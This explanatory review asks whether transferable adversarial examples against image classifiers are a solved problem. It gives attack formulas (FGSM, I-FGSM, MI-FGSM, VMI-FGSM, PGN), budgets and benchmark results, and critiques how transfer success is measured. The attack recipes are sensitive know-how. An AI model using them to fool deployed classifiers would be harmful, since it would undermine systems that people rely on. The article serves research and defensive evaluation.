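# Are transferable adversarial examples a solved problem in image classification?

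## How an adversarial example made on one classifier can fool another

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it but people still see the original object. Some of these images transfer, meaning that an attacker makes one using a model they can inspect and it also fools a second model whose internals they have never seen. Researchers noticed this in 2013. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred published methods for making such images. Whether the problem is solved depends a good deal on which classifier is under attack and what the attacker wants it to do.

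### Classifiers, scores and gradients

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. It receives the image as a row of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for each pixel. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which turn those numbers into one score per label and return the label with the highest score. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

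Most of the images in this research come from two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version of ImageNet that became the standard benchmark, a collection of photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one true label out of 1,000. Its 2012 edition has 1,431,167 annotated images. CIFAR-10 is much smaller. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog and truck. With three colour values per pixel, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

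During training, a loss function measures how wrong the network is on each image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, using the gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values instead.

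### Making an adversarial example within a budget

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image, since otherwise the attacker could just paste in a picture of something else. The limit, called the perturbation budget or ε, is the most that any pixel value may change, written as a fraction of 255. A pixel value of 120 may range from 104 to 136 at 16/255, and from 116 to 124 at 4/255. All the values in the image may change by that much at once. Wang and colleagues give 16/255 as common practice in transfer research. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had already kept to 16/255 or less, on the grounds that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

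Write x for the original image, y for its true label, f for the classifier and L for the loss. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all images x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

In other words, the attacker looks for the image within the budget on which the classifier does worst. Nobody has a practical way to solve this exactly for a deep network, so attacks approximate it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest approximation, which is to treat the loss as if it were a straight-line function of the pixel values near x. On a straight line there is no reason to hold back. The best move is to spend the whole budget on every value, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

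x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and sign reduces each entry to its sign, +1 or −1. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single gradient computation.

The loss of a real network is not a straight line, of course, and one big step can land somewhere much less damaging than the gradient promised. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps of size α and computed the gradient afresh after each one:

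x₀ = x, and then xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The Clip operation moves any value outside the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 16, they moved each value by 1 per step for 20 steps. Later papers call the method I-FGSM, for iterated FGSM. The extra steps make a large difference when the attacker can compute gradients on the model under attack. In tests by Wang and colleagues on ResNet-50, a widely used network, FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of images and I-FGSM on 99.6%, both with a budget of 16/255.

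### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can see

Both formulas produce untargeted attacks, which push the image away from its true label and succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label. Kurakin and colleagues complained that on ImageNet such attacks can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They also built a targeted version, which aims for the label to which the network gave the lowest probability for each image. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label that the attacker chose beforehand. It requires only a small change to the formula. The attacker replaces y with the chosen label and steps against the gradient instead of along it, so that the loss for the chosen label falls. Success is harder, though, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can hit any of 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack must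 hit one.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients directly. Few real attackers have this much access. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its classification of attacks on machine learning, says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst possible adversary.

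An attacker who cannot look inside a model may still be able to send it images and see its answers. A query attack uses each answer to improve the image a little. Some query attacks estimate the gradient from the model's scores, while others need only the final label. According to NIST, recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That takes little computing, but an operator could notice several hundred near-identical images arriving from one account.

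A transfer attack also avoids the queries. The attacker obtains another classifier, called the surrogate model, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the resulting image to the victim model, the one the attacker wants to fool. In the strict sense, a transfer attack sends the victim no queries before that image, but NIST also counts attacks that query the victim to train the surrogate.

### A toy case with three pixel values

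The attacker optimises the image against one classifier, so it isn't obvious why it should fool another. An example with three pixel values is enough to show why it can.

In a simplified example, two classifiers label three-pixel images as "cat" or "dog". Each multiplies the pixel values by its own weights, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. It labels the image "dog" if the score is above zero and "cat" if it is below. The surrogate's weights are (1, −2, 3) and the victim's are (2, −1, −1). The image shows a cat, and both models label it correctly. The attacker wants to push the victim's score above zero but can read only the surrogate's weights.

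With a linear score, the loss on "cat" rises whenever the score rises, so the gradient has the same signs as the weights. FGSM on the surrogate then changes the three values by (+ε, −ε, +ε). The surrogate's score moves by

(1)(ε) + (−2)(−ε) + (3)(ε) = 6ε

and the same change moves the victim's score by

(2)(ε) + (−1)(−ε) + (−1)(ε) = 2ε.

An attacker with full access to the victim would have changed the values by (+ε, −ε, −ε) and moved its score by 4ε, twice as far as the transferred step does. The best direction of change is the same for both models on the first two values but opposite on the third, so the attacker's change to the third value slightly helps the victim classify the image correctly.

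Whether half the shift is enough depends on the image. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget is 16/255, so the transferred attack raises the victim's score by 2ε, about 0.13, and the white-box attack raises it by 4ε, about 0.25. Either attack makes the victim label a cat image "dog" if its original score is −0.1. At −0.2 only the white-box attack does, and at −0.3 neither does. A transferred attack can also move the score in the wrong direction. If the victim's third weight were −4, the surrogate's step would change the victim's score by −ε, further into "cat".

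*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a ratio for the same comparison in real networks. It takes the effect on the victim's output of a perturbation made using the surrogate and divides it by the effect of one made using the victim itself. In the toy case, the ratio is one half when the effect is measured as the change in score.

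That half is perhaps surprising, because the two models' weight vectors are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.11. But the attacker doesn't need the models to agree closely. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the perturbation only needs to have a positive dot product with the gradient of the victim's loss, and ε needs to be large enough. Randomly chosen signs would move the victim's score by zero on average, so any systematic agreement between the models helps the attacker.

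The gain also grows with the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for a linear model with n weights of average size m, the white-box step moves the score by εmn. The budget per pixel value, ε, stays fixed as n grows from 3 to 150,528. If two large linear models had weights of equal size and only 55% of those weights agreed in sign, the transferred step would still have a tenth of the white-box effect, which may be enough to fool the second model when n is large.

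### From the toy case to real networks

Real networks are not linear, so their gradients change direction as the image changes. I-FGSM follows each change in the surrogate's gradient, including changes that the victim doesn't share. This would explain why, when Wang and colleagues made images on ResNet-50 and tested them on other models at 16/255, I-FGSM did worse than the cruder FGSM, even though its images had fooled ResNet-50 almost every time. I-FGSM's images fooled the older network VGG-16 in 36.5% of cases, compared with 54.6% for FGSM. On a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, the figures were 7.5% and 11.9%. Much of the later work on attack methods has been on ways to keep the image from fitting its surrogate too closely.

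Transfer also depends on the size of the perturbation. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first extensive transfer study on ImageNet, and used 100 images that all five of its models labelled correctly. Adversarial images with an average change (a root mean square) below 2 on the scale of 0 to 255 fooled the model they were made on but did not transfer well. At an average change of about 23, images made on the network ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 in 81% of cases. That is a large change, since an attack that can alter each pixel value by at most 16/255 cannot average more than 16.

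Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of their different ImageNet models were roughly orthogonal to each other. Truly linear models with such gradients would show hardly any transfer. The toy linear case correctly shows that transfer is partial and depends on how far two models agree, but it can't fully explain where that agreement comes from, and researchers still argue over several theories.

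### How researchers noticed transfer, and why it matters for security

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial example" and reported that these examples can fool other networks. The researchers expected the exact perturbation that fools a network to be a chance result of that network's training. To check, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half, and a third network with the same shape as the first on the second half. Then they altered test images until the first network got every one wrong.

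The second network got 26.2% of those images wrong and the third 5.9%. Random noise of about the same strength produced error rates of around 2.5%, so the perturbations had a small but real effect on the third network, which had shared no training images with the first. When Szegedy and colleagues scaled up the same perturbations from an average strength of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 98% for the second network and 43% for the third. Random noise of that strength still kept the error rate below 3%.

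A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that models fooled by the same example often give it the same wrong label. They made adversarial digits using a deep network and tested a simple linear classifier on them. When both models were wrong, their labels matched 84.6% of the time.

Keeping a model secret may not protect it from adversarial examples made on another model. Researchers soon showed this on working systems. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports attacks on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, although attackers in that line of work trained their surrogates on labels obtained by querying the victim. Liu and colleagues fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image classification service, without querying it for training labels. They made their images on public ImageNet models and knew neither Clarifai's model nor its training data. Kurakin and colleagues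 printed altered photographs of a washing machine and got a phone app to mislabel them through the camera, again without access to the app's model.

Real attackers may not need these methods yet. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using surrogate models or gradients.

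## What "solved" would mean, and how success is counted

The case for calling transferable adversarial examples a solved problem rests on the premises that transfer attacks now fool unseen classifiers on almost every image, and that the classifiers in those tests are representative of the ones people would want to attack or protect. If both are true, attackers have little left to work out.

Nobody seems to have argued in print that the problem is solved. The argument here is reconstructed from published success rates, some of which are very high. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the strongest attack fooled each of seven undefended models on more than 90% of the images, but they still list stronger defences, targeted attacks and more realistic scenarios as remaining challenges. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests 23 attacks against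 11 defences and reports that most transfer attacks still cannot achieve substantial success when the attacker chooses the label the model should output.

High success rates also predate most current methods. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest held in 2017, says that one team's images fooled many public undefended networks at rates close to or above 90%, with a budget of 16/255. The same team found that its targeted attack did not transfer well. If high rates on undefended networks were enough to call the problem solved, it would have been nearly solved by then.

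The premise about representative classifiers looks weaker. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* criticises the usual practice of testing transfer between models trained on exactly the same dataset. A real attacker may not have the victim's data, so such tests probably overstate how well attacks transfer. Tests on defended models were also lacking for a long time. *SoK* (2024), a survey that compares attacks by what the attacker knows, covered no transfer attacks that had been tried on a defended model, so it left open whether its findings on transfer extended to such models.

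### Standards for the attacker and for the defender

People could reasonably mean quite different things by "solved":

- Some adversarial examples transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had shown this by 2013.
- Nearly every image transfers to a classifier without a defence.
- The unseen classifier gives the particular label that the attacker chose.
- Transfer works against classifiers with strong defences.
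- The attacker needs little knowledge of the victim, such as its training data, its list of labels or its type of defence.
- Researchers can explain why an image transfers, and predict whether it will before anyone sends it.

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another. An attacker might beat a strong defence because they know exactly which defence it is, but fail against an ordinary classifier trained on unfamiliar data. An attack could also work almost every time without anyone understanding why.

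All six describe success for the attacker. The operator of a classifier would call the problem solved when transferred images stopped working, so a better attack leaves the operator further from a solution. For example, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the benchmark) studies purifiers, which clean an image before the classifier labels it and had seemed to work as a defense. A deliberately simple attack transferred between purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, with a budget of only 4/255.

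### The white-box reference

Even a perfect transfer attack would have a success rate below 100% against some victim models, because some images have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

The toy victim with three pixel values had such an image. The image's original score was −0.3, and even the white-box attack could not get it classified as "dog". Because the classifier is linear, the white-box step was the best possible one. No permitted change to the image would have fooled the classifier, so there was no adversarial example for a transfer attack to find.

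Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against it, puts many more images in this position. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a ResNet-50 this way on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The model labelled 55.45% of unaltered images correctly. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of I-FGSM, using full access to the model and 50 steps from each of ten random starting points, and its accuracy fell to 30.18%. The attack therefore fooled the model on about 46% of the images it had originally labelled correctly. A transfer attack with the same success rate on those images would have matched an attacker with full access.

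That figure is the white-box reference, meaning the success rate of the strongest known white-box attack on the same victim at the same budget. PGD is no longer the strongest known attack, so 46% is a lower bound on the reference. On undefended models the reference is usually close to 100% (I-FGSM reached 99.6% on an ordinary ResNet-50), so 100% is a fair standard for them.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues build the comparison into a formula:

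normalised transfer success = success rate of the transferred images ÷ success rate of the attack run directly on the victim

If a transfer attack fooled Wong and colleagues' model on 30% of the images the model originally labelled correctly, the normalised figure would be 30 ÷ 46, or about two thirds.

The ratio can mislead in two ways. One comes from clean error, the share of unaltered images that the model already mislabels. Suppose an attack on the same model returned every image unchanged. Counted over all images, its success rate would be 44.55%, compared with 69.82% for PGD, so its normalised score would be 64%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues avoid this by using only images that every system in the comparison labels correctly before the attack.

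The other risk is that a weak white-box attack makes transfer look better than it is. Their formula divides by the success rate of the same attack run directly on the victim, which may not be the strongest attack available. A ratio above 1 shows that the white-box attack was too weak, because a white-box attacker could also send the transferred images and so do at least as well with the same budget.

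### How the benchmark of 2026 is set up

Many of the figures on transfer come from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images, each with a true label and a target label for targeted attacks. They resize the images to 224 by 224 pixels. The budget is 16/255, and each step changes a pixel value by at most 1.6/255. Untargeted attacks take 10 steps and targeted attacks take 300. They make the adversarial images on ResNet-50 unless an attack requires something else. Most attacks that don't change the stepping rule run on top of MI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM that carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps.

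Each row of results covers 13 models. Eight are undefended, of which four are convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 itself, and four are vision transformers. The other five have defences. One is adversarially trained, and another uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. In the remaining three, a trained denoiser, a purifying network or a diffusion model is meant to remove the perturbation before classification.

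The benchmark summarises each attack by its average success rate over all 13 models. When ResNet-50 is the surrogate, that average includes the white-box success on ResNet-50, which isn't transfer. This inflates the averages of attacks that fit their surrogate closely. FGSM averages 30.3% and I-FGSM 27.7%, a gap of less than 3 points. Over the 12 models other than the surrogate, they average 28.7% and 21.7%, a gap of 7 points.

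Small differences between attacks also mean little with 1,000 images. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from the choice of images alone. Testing every attack on the same images makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence. Some attacks also make random choices, which add a little more variation. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests five times on 1,000 images, 16 of their 23 attacks gave identical results every time, and the other seven had standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points. They found no statistical analysis in the papers that introduced these attacks.

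### Which images belong in the success rate

The benchmark's formula for untargeted attacks is simple:

success rate = altered images that the victim mislabels ÷ all altered images

By this definition, an image that the victim would have mislabelled anyway counts as a success. Prakash, Moran and colleagues point out in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) that an attacker can succeed on such an image without modifying it. Their classifier mislabelled 24% of 1,000 random ImageNet images, so every attack would have started with a 24% success rate. They therefore kept only the images it labelled correctly.

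Other papers filter images by their results on the surrogate. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) starts with images that the surrogate labels correctly, keeps those whose altered versions fool it, and measures the share of these that also fool the victim. This matches an attacker who tests each altered image on the surrogate and sends only the ones that worked. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also defines the transfer rate as a conditional probability, to isolate transfer from other causes of error, and notes that earlier work used a joint probability.

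An invented example shows how much the results of these rules can differ. An attacker alters 1,000 images that the surrogate labels correctly, and 800 of the altered images fool the surrogate. The victim mislabels 400 of the 1,000 images before they are altered, including 320 of the 800 that later fool the surrogate. After the attack, it mislabels the same 400 and 30 more, all from that group of 800.

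| Images in the count | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All altered images | 430 ÷ 1,000 | 43% |
| Images that fooled the surrogate | 350 ÷ 800 | 44% |
| Images that the victim labelled correctly before | 30 ÷ 600 | 5% |
| Images that meet both conditions | 30 ÷ 480 | 6% |

The attack hardly affected this victim, yet two of the four rates are above 40%. Filtering by the surrogate makes little difference here, but it matters much more when an attack often fails on its own surrogate, as FGSM does.

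The benchmark's results for the adversarially trained model look very similar. Wang and colleagues report success rates of 40.0% for FGSM, 39.7% for I-FGSM and 40.6% for MI-FGSM, and dozens of other attacks score within a few points of these. Since such different attacks get nearly the same result, the model may mislabel about 40% of the images whatever the attacker does. The benchmark's tables can't confirm this or rule it out because they don't include any victim model's error rate on clean images.

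Wang and colleagues cite the paper by Wong and colleagues, who trained two ImageNet models with their own method, but do not say which model they used. The one trained with a budget of 2/255 has a clean error of 39.1%, and the one trained with 4/255 has a clean error of 44.55%. The benchmark's scores fit the first model well but the second badly, because the lowest score is 38.4%, and an attack would have had to accidentally correct about 6% of the images to lower the error that far from 44.55%. This is still an inference, since the benchmark's 1,000 images may be easier or harder than the ones Wong and colleagues used.

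If the floor is about 39%, I-FGSM changed the outcome for only about six images in a thousand. The highest untargeted score on this model, 70.8%, would then mean that the attack succeeded on about 52% of the images the model had labelled correctly. The randomised smoothing defence seems to have a floor too, because many weak attacks score between 26% and 28% on it.

Zhao and colleagues do report clean accuracy, and their figures show the same pattern. They chose 5,000 images that their standard convolutional networks labelled correctly. Their adversarially trained victim, a different model from the one in the benchmark, labelled 77.8% of these correctly before any attack, a clean error of 22.2%. PGD images made on ResNet-50 had a success rate of 22.1%, slightly below the clean error, and most of the other attacks had rates between 22% and 26%. A reader who saw only the success rates might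 think that these attacks beat the defence about a quarter of the time.

Adding a row of error rates on clean images to the results table would prevent the mistake. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on another attack competition, includes such a row, with values from 1.7% to 22.2%.

These low scores probably reflect a failure of transfer rather than a lack of adversarial examples for the victims. The benchmark's budget of 16/255 is four or eight times what Wong and colleagues trained their models to withstand. A white-box attack with that budget would probably fool such a model on most images, so the white-box reference is likely to be high.

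### The size of the budget

Wang, Zheng and colleagues object to the budget of 16/255. A perturbation that large may damage the image so much that many models misclassify it, even if they share no particular weakness. A high untargeted success rate would then measure general damage to the image. Their main test therefore uses 4/255, which allows each pixel value to change by about 1.6% of its range instead of 6.3%.

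They also run targeted attacks at 16/255, because general damage to an image is unlikely to produce one particular label. Targeted attacks at 4/255 were too hard a test to be very useful, since most attacks scored nearly 0%.

Their worry that the perturbation simply damages the image is reasonable, but it can't explain the highest success rates. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full 16/255, yet in the benchmark it fooled the vision transformer ViT on only 11.9% of images. Since ViT evidently still works most of the time despite damage of that kind and size, an attack that fools it on 90% of images must be doing something more specific. The objection is stronger for older networks such as VGG-16, which FGSM fooled on 54.6% of images. Some of that could be plain damage, and a comparison with random noise, like the one by Szegedy and colleagues, would be a good check.

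The choice of budget can also change which attack looks best. Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks at both 16/255 and 8/255. At 16/255, CDA, which trains a separate network to generate perturbations, fooled the classifier DenseNet-121 on 99.2% of images, compared with 79.6% for plain PGD. At 8/255, PGD did better, with 53.9% to CDA's 45.4%. On ViT, halving the budget reduced CDA's success rate from 82.1% to 15.9%. Other attacks depend less on the budget. DI, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, fell only from 99.1% to 92.6% on VGG-19.

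### Mistaking one dog for another

Kurakin and colleagues complained about attacks that only make a model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The complaint applies to much of ImageNet, because many of its classes are closely related. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which wrong labels the victim models give.

One study ran two standard attacks on 19,025 images that seven different networks all labelled correctly. This gave 289,244 cases in which an adversarial example transferred from one network to another. In 71% of these cases, the new label was already among the five that the model had rated most likely for the unaltered image.

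The effect is strongest for canines. When an adversarial example came from a picture of a canine, the victim model classified it as another kind of canine 84.6% of the time. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so a wrong label picked at random would be canine only about 13% of the time. For felines, which have only 13 classes, the share was 51.3%, compared with about 1% for a random wrong label.

Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether confusing two brown dogs should carry the same weight as misreading a road sign. For most purposes, it shouldn't. But discounting all untargeted success by 71% would be wrong, because their two attacks don't represent the whole field. Some attacks cause errors that nobody would call plausible. Zhao and colleagues found that almost all of CDA's images received the label "harp", whatever they originally showed.

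*Investigating Top k White Box and Transferable Black Box Attack* (2022) argues more generally that a success rate doesn't show in detail how strong an attack is. The rate counts how often the true label loses first place, so a drop to second counts as much as a drop to five-hundredth.

Commercial services have their own lists of labels, so attacks on them need a different rule for success. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack on Google Cloud Vision as successful whenever the service's top label for the altered image differed from its top label for the original. Under such a rule, a change from "dog" to "pet" would count as a success even though both labels are correct.

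### Unequal comparisons between attacks

Researchers who propose a new attack normally show that it beats older ones, but these comparisons are often unfair. Wang and colleagues found that several later methods based on improved gradients do worse than VMI-FGSM, a 2021 method, under the same conditions. Zhao and colleagues judged only about half of the published comparisons they examined to be fair.

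Some attacks alter the image at random before computing each gradient. Averaging the gradients from several altered copies improves transfer. With images made on the network Inception-v3 and tested on ResNet-50, a newer attack called VT scored 68.62% and the older DI scored 65.38%, but VT used 20 copies and DI only one. When DI also used 20 copies, it scored 76.46%.

The number of steps causes a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum-based attacks peak within about ten steps and may then get worse, while most other attacks are still improving. No single number of steps is fair to every attack, so they recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps.

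This also affects the seemingly basic finding that I-FGSM transfers worse than the cruder FGSM. *Investigating Top k White Box and Transferable Black Box Attack* reports that I-FGSM transfers better than FGSM if it runs for enough steps. Researchers usually allow just enough steps for a pixel value to reach the edge of the perturbation budget if it moves in the same direction every time. Values that move back and forth don't reach the edge, so I-FGSM ends up with a smaller perturbation than FGSM, which explains at least part of why it transfers worse. Overfitting to the surrogate may therefore account for less of the gap than one would infer from the benchmark figures.

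Two careful evaluations can even rank the same attacks in opposite order. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DI fooled VGG-16 on 71.0% of images and the later attack Admix on 79.9%. Zhao and colleagues tested both on the closely related VGG-19 and got 99.1% for DI and 83.5% for Admix. They ran both attacks with five copies and 50 steps, while the benchmark stopped after ten steps. Image selection and attack details also differed, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

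Extra copies and steps take more computing time, which Wang and colleagues say papers should report. An attack with 20 copies and 50 steps needs 1,000 gradient computations per image, while FGSM needs one. That may still be manageable for someone who wants to fool a classifier with a single picture, but if a paper doesn't report computing time, readers can't tell whether an attack does better because of its method or because it uses more computation. Attacks that train a generator also need additional data and a training run, but can then process each new image quickly.

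Wang and colleagues also recommend saving every altered image in a standard format before testing it, because a real attacker would normally have to do so. Many researchers instead pass the image straight from the attack program to the victim model as floating-point numbers. Ordinary image files store only whole numbers, and rounding shifts each value by at most half a unit. That is up to about 3% of a budget of 16/255 and up to 12.5% of a budget of 4/255, so skipping the save should matter more in the stricter tests. The JPEG format also discards fine detail, which may remove some of the perturbation.

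### How visible the changes are

Researchers mostly rely on the budget to keep the changes hard to see. But two perturbations within 16/255 can look very different, because the budget limits only the largest change to any one pixel value.

Zhao and colleagues compared the altered images with the originals in five ways. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the average size of the change in decibels and is higher when the change is smaller. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. ΔE estimates how different the colours look to a person. LPIPS uses a neural network to compare the features of the two images, and FID compares the statistics of a set of altered images with those of the originals.

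Almost every transfer attack was more visible than plain PGD on these measures. The results below are for images made on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. MI is the momentum method, and GAPF, like CDA, trains a generator. PGD's PSNR of 28.1 corresponds to a typical change of about 10 per pixel value, on a 0 to 255 scale. CDA's typical change is almost 16, so it uses nearly the whole budget across nearly the whole image.

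| Attack | PSNR (higher is less visible) | SSIM (higher is less visible) | LPIPS (lower is less visible) | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 79.6% | 21.2% |
| MI | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 85.7% | 31.4% |
| DI | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 99.0% | 36.9% |
| GAPF | 25.4 | 0.641 | 0.250 | 99.6% | 72.5% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth may be at odds with transfer. The table supports this only in part. DI is almost exactly as visible as PGD on these three measures, though worse on FID, and it transfers much better to DenseNet-121, so some improvement in transfer is possible with little loss of stealth. But on ViT, which is harder to fool, the most successful attack in the table is also clearly more visible.

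They also checked the measures against human judgement. They applied all 24 attacks, including PGD, to each of ten photographs and paired the resulting versions with one another, giving 3,000 pairs. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples judged which image in each pair had the higher visual quality, or whether the two were similar. The attacks that use generators were the least stealthy by these judgements, in line with the numerical measures.

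The study ranks the attacks against each other. It did not test whether people found an altered image suspicious on its own, or whether they could still recognise the object, so it cannot show that a budget of 16/255 is small enough. The judges also knew what kind of image they were looking at, so they may have noticed much more than somebody glancing at a photograph online would.

Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to tell which of the 24 attacks had produced an image, using 400 examples of each. It named the right attack for 60% of new images, compared with about 4% for guessing. So at 16/255, many perturbations carry a recognisable signature that a defender could look for, even where people see only a slightly noisy photograph.

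## Untargeted attacks on undefended classifiers

The case for "solved" is strongest when the victim has no defence and any wrong label counts as a success. In the 2026 benchmark, the OPS attack uses a ResNet-50 to make images that fool each of seven other undefended classifiers between 90.6% and 98.8% of the time. Plain I-FGSM, with the same surrogate and budget (16/255), succeeds between 7.5% and 36.5% of the time. Researchers closed most of that gap in about seven years, using a handful of ideas that are mostly simple to state.

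### Overfitting to the surrogate

I-FGSM fools ResNet-50 itself almost every time, so its poor transfer to other models is usually blamed on overfitting. If that is right, attacking the surrogate harder shouldn't help much. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, ran AutoAttack, a standard tool for finding the weaknesses of a model it has full access to, on a ResNet-50. Its images fooled that model 99.5% of the time and ViT 3.0% of the time, compared with 6.8% on ViT for I-FGSM in the same test. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, increased PGD from 10 steps to 40, and its success rate on ViT rose from 4.2% to 4.3%.

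Taking more steps can even make an attack transfer less well. When Tao and colleagues tested I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 against Inception-v3, the success rate fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty. Overfitting may explain only part of the drop, because pixel values that move back and forth between steps also leave I-FGSM with a weaker perturbation.

### Momentum and averaged gradients

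The oldest remedy is momentum. MI-FGSM, which won both attack tracks of the 2017 competition, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇L(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Dividing by this sum stops one step with a large gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over. A common choice is 1, which keeps all of it.

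Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is +0.5, then −0.2, then +0.4. I-FGSM moves the value up, down and up again, for a net gain of one step. MI-FGSM follows the sign of the running total, which is 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.7, so it moves the value up all three times. A brief reversal, which may well be a quirk of the surrogate, therefore doesn't change the direction. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, momentum raises the attack's success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on ViT.

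Variance tuning looks around the current image as well as back along the path. It defines the "variance" V as the average gradient at random points near the image, minus the gradient at the image itself:

V(x) = average of ∇L(f(x′), y) over points x′ near x − ∇L(f(x), y)

The attack, VMI-FGSM, adds V to the gradient before the momentum step. As Wang and colleagues write the rule, the gradient at the image cancels out, leaving the average gradient over the neighbourhood. Averaging is a sensible remedy because a feature of the loss that disappears when every pixel changes slightly is a poor guide to another network's loss. VMI-FGSM fools ViT on 31.9% of images, about twice the rate of momentum alone, but each step needs many gradients instead of one.

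### Looking for flat regions

Another family of attacks searches for images where the loss is high and stays high for nearby images. If the victim's loss is roughly a shifted or distorted copy of the surrogate's, an image on a broad plateau of the surrogate's loss should still have high loss on the victim, while one on a narrow peak may not. Researchers dispute whether flatness causes transfer, but searching for it does produce strong attacks.

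RAP states the aim most directly. It maximises the loss that remains after an opponent has added the most helpful small correction n to the image:

maximise, over x′ within the budget, the minimum over small n of L(f(x′ + n), y)

PGN instead penalises steepness. It subtracts λ times the length of the gradient from the loss, so that the attack prefers places where the gradient is short. Following this new objective seems to require second derivatives, and for an image of 150,528 values the full table of them has more than 22 billion entries. PGN avoids the table with a finite difference, meaning that it compares the gradients at two points a short distance h apart. If v is the direction of the gradient, scaled to length 1, the attack's direction becomes approximately

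(1 − λ/h) · ∇L(x) + (λ/h) · ∇L(x − h·v)

PGN uses a weighted average of the gradient at the image and the gradient a short step downhill. Although it starts from a different idea than variance tuning, it similarly averages gradients from nearby points.

PGN fools ViT on 50.1% of images in the benchmark. MEF samples nearby points to find where the attack does worst, then tries to raise the loss there. It fools ViT on 68.4% of images, the best result among attacks that change only how the gradient is calculated.

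### Transforming the image

An attacker can also alter the image before the surrogate sees it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) gives the general form:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(T(xₜ)), y)) )

T is a transformation, usually random, and the attack backpropagates the gradient through it to the original pixels. The perturbation then has to work on an image that keeps changing size, position or shape, so it cannot depend on exactly how the surrogate's filters line up with the pixels.

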